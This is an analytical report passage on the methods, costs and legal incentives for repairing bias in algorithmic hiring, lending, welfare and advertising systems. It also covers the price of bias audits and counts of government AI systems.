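New York City lets an employer keep using a tool with a low impact ratio, and EU law lets a platform reject its auditor's recommendations if it explains why. A company that wants to close a gap can change its thresholds, retrain the model, have it predict something else or search for a different model, depending on its access to the system. An employer that leases hiring software may be able to move the cut-off score, but usually only the vendor can retrain the model.

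### Separate thresholds for each group

The simplest repair leaves the model alone and changes the score that people need. In the hiring example, the software selected 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women. The employer could make the two selection rates equal in at least three ways:

| Change | Men selected | Women selected | Who gains an interview | Who loses one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the women's threshold | 60 (30%) | 45 (30%) | 12 women | Nobody |
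| Move both thresholds and keep 93 interviews | 53 (26.5%) | 40 (26.7%) | 7 women | 7 men |
| Raise the men's threshold | 44 (22%) | 33 (22%) | Nobody | 16 men |

Each change reduces the demographic parity gap to about zero, so the gap alone doesn't show whether any women benefited. With 93 interviews, an employer that wanted only to meet the four-fifths rule would need to replace just two men with two women.

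The effect on accuracy depends on whether men and women with the same score are equally likely to be able to do the job. Suppose the employer keeps 93 interviews, and seven women replace seven men, five of whom could do the job. If four of the women could do it, the employer interviews one fewer capable person. But if the software had underrated women, for instance by penalising career breaks, six of the women might be capable, and the employer would interview one more.

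Thresholds that equalise error rates can reduce accuracy far more. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested them on four prediction tasks based on US census surveys, such as whether a person has a job. Overall accuracy and the lowest accuracy in any combined group of race and sex both fell by 13.3 percentage points. Plain accuracy probably overstates the damage, because a model can raise it by predicting the more common outcome. When Tomar gave both outcomes equal weight, the loss was 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off group.

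These losses arise because a new threshold can't make a model better at distinguishing between people in the group it predicts worst. The method therefore equalises error rates by making predictions worse for the other groups, which researchers call "levelling down".

Using a separate threshold for each group takes almost no computing, but the company has to know each person's group when it makes the decision. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* points out that separate thresholds also become impractical as the number of combined groups grows. An employer that wanted to equalise all 14 combined groups in a New York audit would need 14 thresholds, some based on very few people.

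In the United States the main obstacle is legal. With few exceptions, lenders may not use a protected attribute as a variable in a credit model, according to the law firm Relman Colfax's report on an online lender, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). One exception allows special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Since 1991 the Civil Rights Act has also prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, so the changes in the table would probably be illegal for a US employer.

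### Retraining the model

Reweighting changes how much each past record counts in training. Suppose an employer hired 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. If hiring had been unrelated to sex, the employer would have hired 50 of each. A standard method weights hired men and rejected women by 50/60, or 0.83, and hired women and rejected men by 50/40, or 1.25, so that both sexes have a 50% hiring rate in the training data. The model's own selection rates may still differ, because it scores people on other characteristics that vary between the sexes.

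To reweight the training data, a company needs that data, each person's group and the ability to retrain the model, but the finished model doesn't need anyone's group as an input. That probably makes reweighting less risky legally than setting a separate threshold for each group, although a rejected applicant could still object that sex or race affected the training. Retraining a small model takes little computing, and staff are likely to spend more time obtaining the group data and testing the result. Confirming a repair can take more records than finding the original bias, because the remaining gap is smaller.

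Sometimes the bias comes from the outcome the model predicts. Raman and colleagues mention healthcare models that use the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for illness. If one group receives less care for the same illness, its care costs less, and the model ranks its members as healthier than they are. A developer could train the model on diagnoses or test results instead. This repair doesn't use the protected attribute, so it carries little legal risk, but someone has to collect the new outcomes. An employer that has only managers' ratings of its staff might need a year to gather better evidence of performance. It also couldn't compare the old model's accuracy with the new one's, since the two would predict different things.

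### Language models

A company that builds hiring software on someone else's language model can rewrite the model's instructions in minutes, without access to its weights. Retesting is also cheap, since each decision in the AgentFairBench test costs at most about half a cent. But a new instruction may work only in simple test cases, as in the experiment that Morla and colleagues cite.

Only the developer, or a customer whom the developer allows to train its own version, can do further training, because it changes the model's weights. Someone has to write or collect examples of the desired behaviour and check that the training hasn't damaged the model's other abilities. A developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and Raman and colleagues doubt that any universal correction, or careful choice of training data, can make such a model fair everywhere. They want developers to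 study how their choices affect fairness later on, and companies that deploy the models to test their own systems.

A correction can also go too far. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested slightly favoured Black people's and women's names. Overcorrection in training is one possible reason, but the test couldn't identify the cause.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could visit flagged applicants at home or ask them for bank statements. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 characteristics of each applicant, which did not include sex, nationality or age.

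Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on its welfare AI project, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. The estimate covers the whole project, and existing staff did much of the work, so the cost of correcting the bias alone is unknown.

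Investigators first checked the results of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data by nationality and retrained the model, which then wrongly flagged about the same share of Western and non-Western applicants.

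The improvement didn't last. In a live pilot in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the city intended, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The project's manager wanted about another year to improve it, but the city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

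Raising the model's threshold would have been a simple way to reduce the number of people wrongly flagged. The threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 14% of the men and 17% of the women, the gap would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

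Comparing the model with caseworkers is also difficult. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no direct comparison.

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, although its tests had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. An advisory council of welfare recipients and advocates, which had asked the city in 2022 to stop the project, also considered the old process discriminatory. Dropping the model avoided the expense of another repair but did not correct the caseworkers' bias.

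### When closing one gap widens another

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. Other measures of the same model gave different results, as Lighthouse Reports' figures for the version before reweighting show:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
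| Share wrongly flagged among people who didn't need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged people who didn't need investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag was more often wrong when the applicant was Dutch. If the city reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7% and changed nothing else, it would close the gap it had chosen to close. But then only 27.9% of flagged non-Dutch applicants would turn out not to need investigation, compared with 39.6% of flagged Dutch applicants, so the gap on the last measure would grow from about 6 points to 12.

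The gap on that measure grew substantially after the real reweighting. Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed if the groups differ in how many people need investigation. An imperfect model can't equalise all these measures at once in those circumstances, but a more accurate model could still reduce several gaps together.

Repairing bias against one group can also harm another. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting by nationality widened that gap.

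Tomar looked for the same problem in combined groups. In 94% of the cases where separate thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap by at least 1 point, either the gap between combined groups widened or accuracy fell in the worst-off combined group. For two methods that change only the training data, one of them reweighting, the figures were 30% and 36%. However, rerunning an unrepaired model with different random settings and samples produced the same pattern 55% of the time. Among thresholds that lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, the rate was 62%, too close to 55% to rule out chance.

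### Searching for an alternative to Upstart's model

A company can also look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap. The most detailed public account of such a search is about Upstart, whose software helps banks and investors decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (a civil rights organisation) and the Student Borrower Protection Center objected to Upstart's use of data on borrowers' education.

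Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. Under an agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), it also accepted Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm worked with two groups of statistical experts until March 2024. Upstart gave them applicant and loan data, its model's variables and a tool for calculating prices. The safeguards protecting this confidential information made the tests much more laborious than they would be if done inside a company or for a regulator.

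The monitor's search went through four steps:

1. Compare approval rates. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, which the monitor treated as large enough to justify a search.
2. Try many combinations of Upstart's existing variables and many training settings.
3. Retrain the model for each promising combination, then measure its prediction error and the gaps in approval.
4. Reject models that predicted much worse or created a significant new gap for another group.

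Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two of the resulting models, Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares them with the model Upstart was using when the search began.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
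| Lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would have earned more from either model, because it receives a fee for each loan, while its partners would have borne the expected loss. The estimate of that loss may be too high, because it assumes that Upstart's existing model predicted every borrower's risk correctly. In a check on earlier borrowers, all three models predicted too many defaults. The public version of the report gives the expected cost of Model 2 but withholds many exact results as confidential, including how much of the gap the model would have closed.

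### The dispute over lost accuracy

Upstart and the monitor couldn't agree on how much less accurate an acceptable alternative model could be. Upstart tests its models on several subsets of its data and averages the errors. The monitor calculated that the standard error of this average was 10 points. It would accept any alternative whose error was less than 10 points above the existing model's, so it considered Model 2 acceptable and Model 4 too inaccurate.

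Upstart compares two models subset by subset, which can detect much smaller differences. Suppose the existing model's errors on five subsets are 500, 520, 480, 510 and 490, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The monitor would accept the alternative because 5 points is less than the standard error of the existing model's average, which is about 7 points. Upstart would reject it because it did worse on all five subsets.

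Upstart's method is better for testing whether an alternative predicts worse, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. The monitor's limit is a poor measure of that too, because using 15 subsets instead of five shrinks it from 10 points to about 5, although the money at stake is the same. Upstart usually doesn't replace a model for an improvement of less than 1 point, which suggests that it could also tolerate a loss of that size. Accepting Model 2's loss of 4.8 points would need a better justification.

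The monitor had some evidence that even larger losses of accuracy might not matter. It trained an alternative model on loans made before December 2018. On loans from that period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than a comparison model's. On loans from early 2019, the difference was only 0.4 points, and the alternative did better on two of five subsets. But the monitor had chosen which variables to remove using data from after 2018, and this may have helped the alternative. The test also doesn't show whether the smaller racial gap lasted.

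Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so Model 2 never went into use. The company adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, such as searching for alternatives whenever a ratio falls below 0.90, but rejected the proposed loss of accuracy. It offered its own search method instead, but the monitor did not validate Upstart's claims about it, according to the joint announcement published by Protect Borrowers. Upstart planned to use this method only for ratios below 0.80 because of the method's operating costs. Relman Colfax warned that a company that insists on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model.

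### Whether fairness has to cost accuracy

Developers usually choose the model that scores best on their measure of accuracy, so a model chosen partly for fairness tends to score lower. Relman Colfax found these losses in accuracy common in its work with lenders, although it also cites research suggesting they may not be inevitable.

The opposing view is that many models predict almost equally well. A developer who never measured the gap between groups had no reason to pick the model with the smallest gap, so switching to a fairer one may reduce accuracy very little. Model 2 supports this view, at least for default, which it predicted as well as Upstart's existing model did. Its higher error seems to have come mainly from predicting early repayment.

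Tomar's results suggest that near-ties between repairs are common. Two audits of the same task that differed only in their random settings and the records they sampled produced different repair recommendations 54% of the time. But the repair method matters a great deal. When separate thresholds narrowed a gap, accuracy stayed within 1 point of the unrepaired model's in only 1.7% of cases.

Some of the apparent cost may also come from incomplete data. Lenders don't know whether the people they rejected would have repaid, so the test data leaves those people out. If a fairer model would approve more of them, the test results don't count the good borrowers among them.

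A company can also lose accuracy by trying to fix a gap that is due only to chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a training method that mainly penalises gaps too large for chance to explain. On three standard datasets with many small groups, the method balanced fairness and accuracy better than those it was compared with. The case for repair is therefore strongest when the gap is clearly real and the system's developer hasn't yet looked for alternatives.

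### Meta's court-supervised repair

Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing ads required the company to correct bias continuously. The two sides use the term "variance" for the difference between the people who see an ad and the people eligible to see it. A variance of 10% means, roughly, that one view in ten would have to go to someone from another group for the two audiences to match.

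The consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checks the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for housing ads with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024:

| | Target share of ads | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
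| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but about one ad in seven still had a racial variance above 10%. Guidehouse recalculated the shares and got exactly the same numbers as Meta, but it started from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, which makes the confirmation weaker. It had no data on individual users, so it tested Meta's methods on invented data. The results depended on the probability Meta required before counting a user in a racial group. Meta used 50%, which Guidehouse considered reasonable.

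Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, slightly more than pymetrics paid for its audit. The penalty was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. Advertisers bear a continuing cost, because the system reduces their ads' reach and raises the price per person reached, as Imana and colleagues found. The repair also depends on advertisers' honesty, because it applies only to ads that they themselves identify as housing, job or credit ads, as Ebadolahi (2025) notes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*.

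Regular checks give Meta's repair an advantage over Amsterdam's. If the system stops working, the next report should show the failure. Court supervision, due to last until 27 June 2026, also gave Meta a reason to respond.

### Why these cases don't give a typical price

The figures from Amsterdam, Upstart and Meta cannot be meaningfully averaged because Amsterdam's is spending on an entire project, Upstart's is a forecast of lost profit, and Meta's is a penalty plus higher advertising costs.

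The cases are also unusual because Upstart and Meta acted under outside pressure, and Amsterdam had seen earlier Dutch welfare algorithms end in scandal. Companies have little reason to publish the details when a fix is quick, or when they find it too expensive and keep the biased model. The typical cost could therefore be much lower or much higher than in these cases. Lenders also disagree about how much accuracy they can give up for fairness. Some adopt fairer models as long as a standard measure of accuracy falls by less than a set amount, such as 5%, while Upstart argues that its investors are too sensitive to accuracy for such a rule.

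### The weakening legal incentive

Leaving a biased model unrepaired also has an expected cost, and in the United States much of it comes from disparate-impact law. As Relman Colfax described lending law in 2024, a lender could be liable for a large gap in outcomes between groups if another model would reasonably serve its business needs as well with a smaller gap. This gave lenders a reason to search for alternatives, but it also made searching risky, because a lender that found a fairer model and didn't use it had created evidence for a plaintiff.

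The Justice Department's opinion against the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines and the EEOC's plan to rescind parts of its selection guidelines weaken federal pressure on employers to correct bias. Employers still have an incentive to correct it because private plaintiffs and states can sue.

Reducing the risk of a lawsuit can change whether a company repairs a biased model. Suppose a repair costs $150,000 a year and would remove a 5% yearly chance of a lawsuit costing $5 million. The expected saving is $250,000 a year, so the repair pays for itself. If the chance were 2% instead, the expected saving would be $100,000, and a company that considers only money would leave the model as it is.

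The change may also affect which repairs companies choose. Treating individuals differently because of their race or sex remains illegal, so a repair that uses those attributes is still risky, and it now offers less protection. Companies can avoid that risk by removing an input or having the system predict a more suitable outcome. They would still need to know each applicant's race or sex to check that the gap had narrowed, and the EEOC plans to stop requiring employers to keep those records.

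## Prices, contracts and official estimates of what an audit costs

Published figures for the cost of a bias audit range from under $2,000 to several hundred thousand dollars, mainly because they cover very different amounts of work.

### What New York hiring audits cost

Few auditors publish their prices. One that does, Bias Audit USA, charges $1,950 for an audit of one hiring tool under New York City's law and $3,950 for two or three tools. A guide on the firm's website, *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026), puts the usual starting price from independent auditors at $1,500 to $2,000 for one tool. Large firms commonly charge in the low to middle five figures for several tools or messy data.

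These figures come from a seller. Langley cites no survey or contracts to support the market range, and a five-figure range makes a flat fee of $1,950 look attractive. Signed contracts would be better evidence, but New York's law doesn't require employers to disclose what they paid. The pymetrics contract, for $104,465, is a rare public example of a bias audit's price.

The two prices are so far apart because the New York fee pays mostly for arithmetic. According to Bias Audit USA's *Independent AEDT bias audit*, the firm calculates the impact ratios, signs the result and delivers what the employer must publish. At $150 an hour, the rate that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) assumed for outside cybersecurity auditors of mid-sized firms, $1,950 would pay for 13 hours and the pymetrics fee for about 700. Thirteen hours is enough time to tidy a table of applicants, calculate the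 ratios and write a summary, but not to read source code or find out whether the employer left some rejected applicants out of the table.

Langley says the price rises with the number of tools, messy data, repairs and retesting, and the need to estimate applicants' sex or race. The last item is odd in a guide to New York audits because the city's rules forbid auditors to infer either one, so an employer couldn't use the estimates to comply.

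Langley also tells employers they need a new audit after any significant change to the tool, such as retraining. The law sets only a one-year limit, and a seller of audits gains from the broader reading. The advice still has a good statistical basis, since an audit describes only the version tested. Under that advice, an employer whose vendor updates the tool twice a year would need three audits, for $5,850.

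Price probably doesn't explain why so few employers had posted an audit in 2023. Fees may have been higher then, but a $1,950 audit costs less than the maximum penalty for two days of illegal use. Employers probably had more reason to worry about publishing the ratios than about paying the fee.

### The European Union's estimates

The European Commission paid for a cost study before it proposed the AI Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, listed the tasks the law would create, estimated the minutes each would take and multiplied the time by a wage. For an average AI system worth €170,000, they estimated 343 hours a year at €32 an hour, or €10,977. Extra data, security testing and part of an employee's salary added €18,300, bringing the total to €29,277, or 17% of the system's value.

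This is the cost of meeting five requirements, including record-keeping and human oversight, not the price of a bias audit. The item closest to an audit is the work on accuracy and robustness, which includes tests with outside experts. Renda and colleagues estimate that this work takes 79 hours of staff time plus €8,200 of other spending.

Many companies already do some of this work, and subtracting it lowers the total to €18,629 by 2025. The total excludes a formal assessment of whether the system meets the rules, which would add 13.5% of the system's value, or about €23,000. It also excludes a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing and checking products. A company might need one, and setting it up could cost as much as €330,000.

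Renda and colleagues also left out lawyers' fees, which ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour, because they couldn't tell how many hours a company would need. Forty hours would add between €10,000 and €64,000, and the higher figure would more than triple the yearly cost.

These choices led to a public dispute. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced a report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that also put the cost for a smaller firm at up to €400,000. CEPS, the research institute that had led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the law's main requirements would apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of all AI systems.

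CEPS was right about the €31 billion. The study's highest yearly projections for 2021 to 2025, which cover every AI system in the EU, add up to €31.3 billion, and a tenth of that is €3.1 billion. CEPS had a weaker case on the €400,000, which is roughly the €330,000 for setting up a quality system plus €71,400 for a year's upkeep. CEPS accepted that a firm without such a system would bear the full cost. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said they had left this cost out of the official estimate because most companies making AI systems already had a quality system. That is more plausible for a medical-device maker than for a start-up selling hiring software.

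Renda and colleagues had doubts about the outside assessments too. The EU relies on "notified bodies", organisations that check products against its rules. Experts told the researchers that these bodies seldom tested software even in medical devices, because they lacked the skills and feared liability for missed faults. The researchers' sources expected high prices in the early years because there would be few assessors and many applicants.

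*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry article in The Parliament Magazine, cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that puts the yearly cost much higher, at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification. The certification figure is about nine times the 2021 study's €23,000. The comparison is rough, because the older figure is for one system and the newer one may be for a whole company. The association also represents firms that would have to pay, and its figure is another forecast, made before the high-risk rules applied.

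EU institutions have since accepted that costs are rising, though for a different reason. In November 2025 the European Commission warned that missing technical standards and delays in appointing assessment bodies could significantly increase companies' costs. The Council of the EU's published text of the 2026 regulation amending the AI Act describes the burden as "heavier than expected".

### California's estimates

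In August 2024, California's privacy agency estimated the cost of new rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The table lists the agency's assumptions alongside the European ones.

| Work | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: staff time for one AI system, per year | 343 | €32 | €10,977 |
| California: risk assessment | 120 | $56.40 | $6,768 |
| California: rules on automated decisions | 240–360 | $91.14 | $21,874–$32,810 |
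| California: outside cybersecurity audit, firm with revenue of $100 million to $1 billion | 1,000 | $150 | $150,000 |
| California: outside cybersecurity audit, firm with revenue above $1 billion | 1,250 | $290 | $362,500 |

The first three rows assume that a company's own employees do the work, and their wages are a poor guide to the price of an external audit. An outside auditor charging $150 an hour for the EU's 343 hours would bill about $51,000, roughly four times the European figure at the exchange rate Renda and colleagues used.

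The hours are low partly because the agency counted only work that existing laws didn't already require. It said that a complete risk assessment typically takes several employees months of work, and that the 120 hours cover organising information the company should already have. For automated decisions, it assumed four to six hours a day for 60 working days, based on its own understanding of the rules.

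CalChamber (2024), a business group, objected that benefits, overtime and other expenses add 30% or more to wages, and that $150 an hour looked low for an outside auditor. It calculated that raising pay by 30% would add more than $1 billion to the total. That figure is consistent with the agency's first-year estimate of $3.5 billion, but CalChamber opposed the rules and so had reason to prefer a high number.

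The estimates for automated decisions then fell sharply. In preliminary figures from July 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) had assumed as an upper limit that all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would have to comply, at a cost of $1.43 billion. In August it averaged three scenarios to estimate a first-year cost of $835 million. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency expects only 5,233 firms to be affected, at a cost of $448 million over ten years. The estimated ten-year cost of the whole package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

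The saving came from the agency narrowing the definition of an automated decision and removing duties, not from the work becoming cheaper. One of those duties concerned bias directly. The draft would have required firms that identify or profile people by physical traits, as face recognition does, to test the technology for discrimination or review the supplier's test. The final rules drop that section, so part of the saving comes from less testing.

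The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that a typical business will pay $6,058 to $65,312 initially and then $20,431 a year. Those amounts cover the whole package of rules, and cybersecurity audits make up 71% of the package's total cost. Firms have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions, so it is too early to compare the forecasts with actual costs.

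### What the computing costs

An outside test of a language model can cost less than $2. In the earlier example, an auditor needed 115 CVs, each submitted under a man's and a woman's name, to detect an 8-point gap. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If each query contains 1,500 tokens of CV and job advertisement and the model replies with ten tokens, each query costs $0.0078 and all 230 cost about $1.79. The table starts from that test and adds one complication at a time.

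| Test | Decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 115 CVs, two names each | 230 | $1.79 |
| Six names each, for three racial groups and two sexes | 690 | $5.38 |
| Every query sent three times | 2,070 | $16 |
| The same test in five languages | 10,350 | $81 |
| 1,000 tokens of output per decision instead of ten | 10,350 | $388 |
| An agent carries out each decision in many steps | 10,350 | about $19,000 |

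The cost also depends on the model. At the prices in *TraceBench*, the first test would cost $0.72 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.11 with MiniMax M2.7.

Repeating a test shows how much a model's answers vary by chance. Morla and colleagues sent most of their queries two or three times. In Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, each agent attempts 89 tasks five times each, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

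Costs rise sharply for agents, which read files, call other software and revise their work before they finish. Morla and colleagues cite a project that spent close to $40,000 on 21,730 runs, and the last row uses its average of $1.84 per run. Harder tasks cost more. In *Video2World* (2026), where coding agents build interactive models of scenes from videos, one task cost about $14 with Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 and about $6 with GPT-6 Astra. At $14 each, the 10,350 decisions would cost about $145,000, though screening a CV should take far fewer steps.

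The cost of evaluating AI agents in other fields can grow quickly. Running nine systems through the 222 tasks in *Video2World* cost about $9,700. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a software-engineering test cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model, so 30 passes during development would cost $66,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance is falling, but the overall cost of testing models is rising.

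*EarlyEval* cuts the cost of a test by predicting an agent's result before the agent finishes, and the surrogate method in *Audit Me If You Can* needs up to 40 times fewer queries than a standard sampling method, Morla and colleagues note. A saving that large would reduce a cost of $19,000 to less than $500, though it would hardly matter for an $81 test. Predicting results early is riskier in a bias audit than in a ranking of agents, because slightly worse predictions for one group's applications could hide a small gap between groups or make one appear where none exists.

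In audits of simple decisions, human work costs far more than computing. The earlier audit of error rates needed about 2,020 CVs and about 500 hours of recruiters' time to judge which applicants were capable. At California's blended wage of $56.40 an hour, the recruiters' time would cost about $28,000, compared with $16 to run the CVs through GPT-5.5.

### Whether AI agents make audits cheaper

AI agents can take over some of that human work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, that looks for faults in the tasks used to test other models. Running the agent cost between 40 and 80 cents per task on average, or $200 to $400 for a 500-task test. The price is low partly because the agent rereads much of the same text, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has already stored.

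Checking the 115 invented CVs for mistakes would cost about $70 with a similar agent, at 60 cents each, and about $4,300 with a person who spent 15 minutes on each at $150 an hour. This saving applies only to checking the test materials, and someone still has to decide what to measure and judge whether the company's data are complete.

Someone also has to check the agent's reports. In Liu and Yang's experiment with medical models, 60% of the agent's checkable reports failed. If an agent made 20 reports about a hiring tool and a person spent 15 minutes checking each, the checking would cost $750, nearly twice the price of the largest test in the table that doesn't use agents. Checking also doesn't reveal what the agent missed. To find that out, an auditor would have to plant known faults or examine part of the system independently.

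Auditors may read much more when reading is cheap, which can raise the total bill, as it did for the investigators who used $400,000 of computing credit at OpenAI.

Automation would help less with New York's audits, because a spreadsheet already calculates the ratios in seconds and the law requires an independent auditor. Much of the $1,950 presumably pays for the auditor's time and signature, and for finding customers.

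### Who pays

Companies pay for most audits, and the low price of a New York audit both strengthens and weakens the auditor's independence. An auditor who wants to earn $150,000 a year at $1,950 per audit needs 77 clients, so losing one who dislikes the result has little effect on income, whereas the pymetrics fee came from a single client. But cheap audits bring in little money unless clients return every year, and a reputation for low ratios could drive many of them away at once. A flat fee removes only the most obvious conflict of interest, which is payment that depends on the result.

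Before New York's officials finished the rules, most speakers at a public hearing wanted real third parties to carry out the audits, and some raised conflicts of interest, according to Holistic AI, which sells AI audits. The final rules still let the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor.

O'Neil's objection to auditors who sell repairs also applies here, because Langley lists help with fixing a tool as an optional extra. An auditor who helps change the tool might also count as one of its developers, and New York's rules would then bar that auditor from testing it.

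Regulators spend much less than companies do. California's agency expects to spend an extra $129,035 a year to handle complaints and the documents firms submit under the new rules. That is about $2.50 for each of the 52,326 businesses, while the agency expects a typical business to spend $20,431 a year. The agency can hardly check most of what companies report about themselves with so little money.

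Foundations and universities can pay for audits that no company wants. They can afford paired tests of a language model, but tests of agents are harder to afford. *The Price of Progress* argues that high costs have made independent and academic benchmarking prohibitive and led to the rise of private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only some of their information. The company under test can solve the money problem by providing free computing, but it can then decide how large the test will be.

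A regulator could also collect the fee from employers and choose the auditor. The auditor would then depend on the regulator for its next job instead of on the employer. At Bias Audit USA's price, 1,000 audits would cost $1.95 million, the same as if each employer had hired its own auditor. The regulator would need staff to run the scheme, and someone would still have to pay extra for any audit that went beyond calculating ratios.

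## How many systems are in operation and how many can be audited

A regulator that wanted to buy 1,000 audits a year would need a list of systems to choose from, and nobody has a complete one. Governments publish partial lists of the AI their own agencies use, medical regulators list the products they authorise, and organisations report some of their systems in surveys. Most private companies don't have to report their AI systems to anyone.

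### Partial counts

| List | Date | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City agencies | 2025 | Tools that help make decisions with a material effect on the public | 86 |
| New York State agencies | December 2025 | AI that directly affects the public | 19 |
| US federal agencies | 2025 | Uses of AI, from planned to retired | 3,611 |
| Public bodies in Latin America | Summer 2026 | Algorithms that researchers have documented | 234 |
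| AI medical devices in the US | September 2026 | Products authorised since 1995 | 1,614 |

New York City's total comes from the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). Of the 58 agencies that took part in 2025, 19 reported at least one tool. The total rose from 55 the year before. One tool ranks child-welfare investigations by the predicted risk of severe harm, because the review team can check only about 3,000 of some 50,000 cases a year. Many of the others matter less for bias. The list includes both decades-old models that match ambulance crews with nearby hospitals and recent versions of ChatGPT, according to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). In August 2026 the State Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's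 AI governance* (2026).

New York State's list of its AI systems is clearly incomplete. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported anything, and Zou (2026) found in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that several well-known systems were missing. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed a document checker and a translation tool but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010. The State Police aren't on the list, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors threats. The head of the state's technology office guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be". California reported no high-risk AI in its government.

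The federal total is much larger, but only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About 9% had been retired. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 without any major change in what the agency did, because it began to include research projects. Estimates of the growth rate also differ, with Global Government Forum giving 105% and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) giving 69%, because the two start from different totals for 2024.

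The federal list also excludes the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB), doesn't require agencies to list commercial off-the-shelf AI individually unless it is "high-impact".

Self-reporting can inflate a count, as NASA's research projects show, but more often leads to an undercount. Agency staff have to decide whether a tool is AI and whether it affects the public, often with vague guidance and little training. Saying yes creates paperwork and invites criticism, and usually nobody checks when they say no. New York State's technology office warns that it hasn't independently validated its own list. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom also publish registers of government algorithms, which rely on self-reporting by public bodies too.

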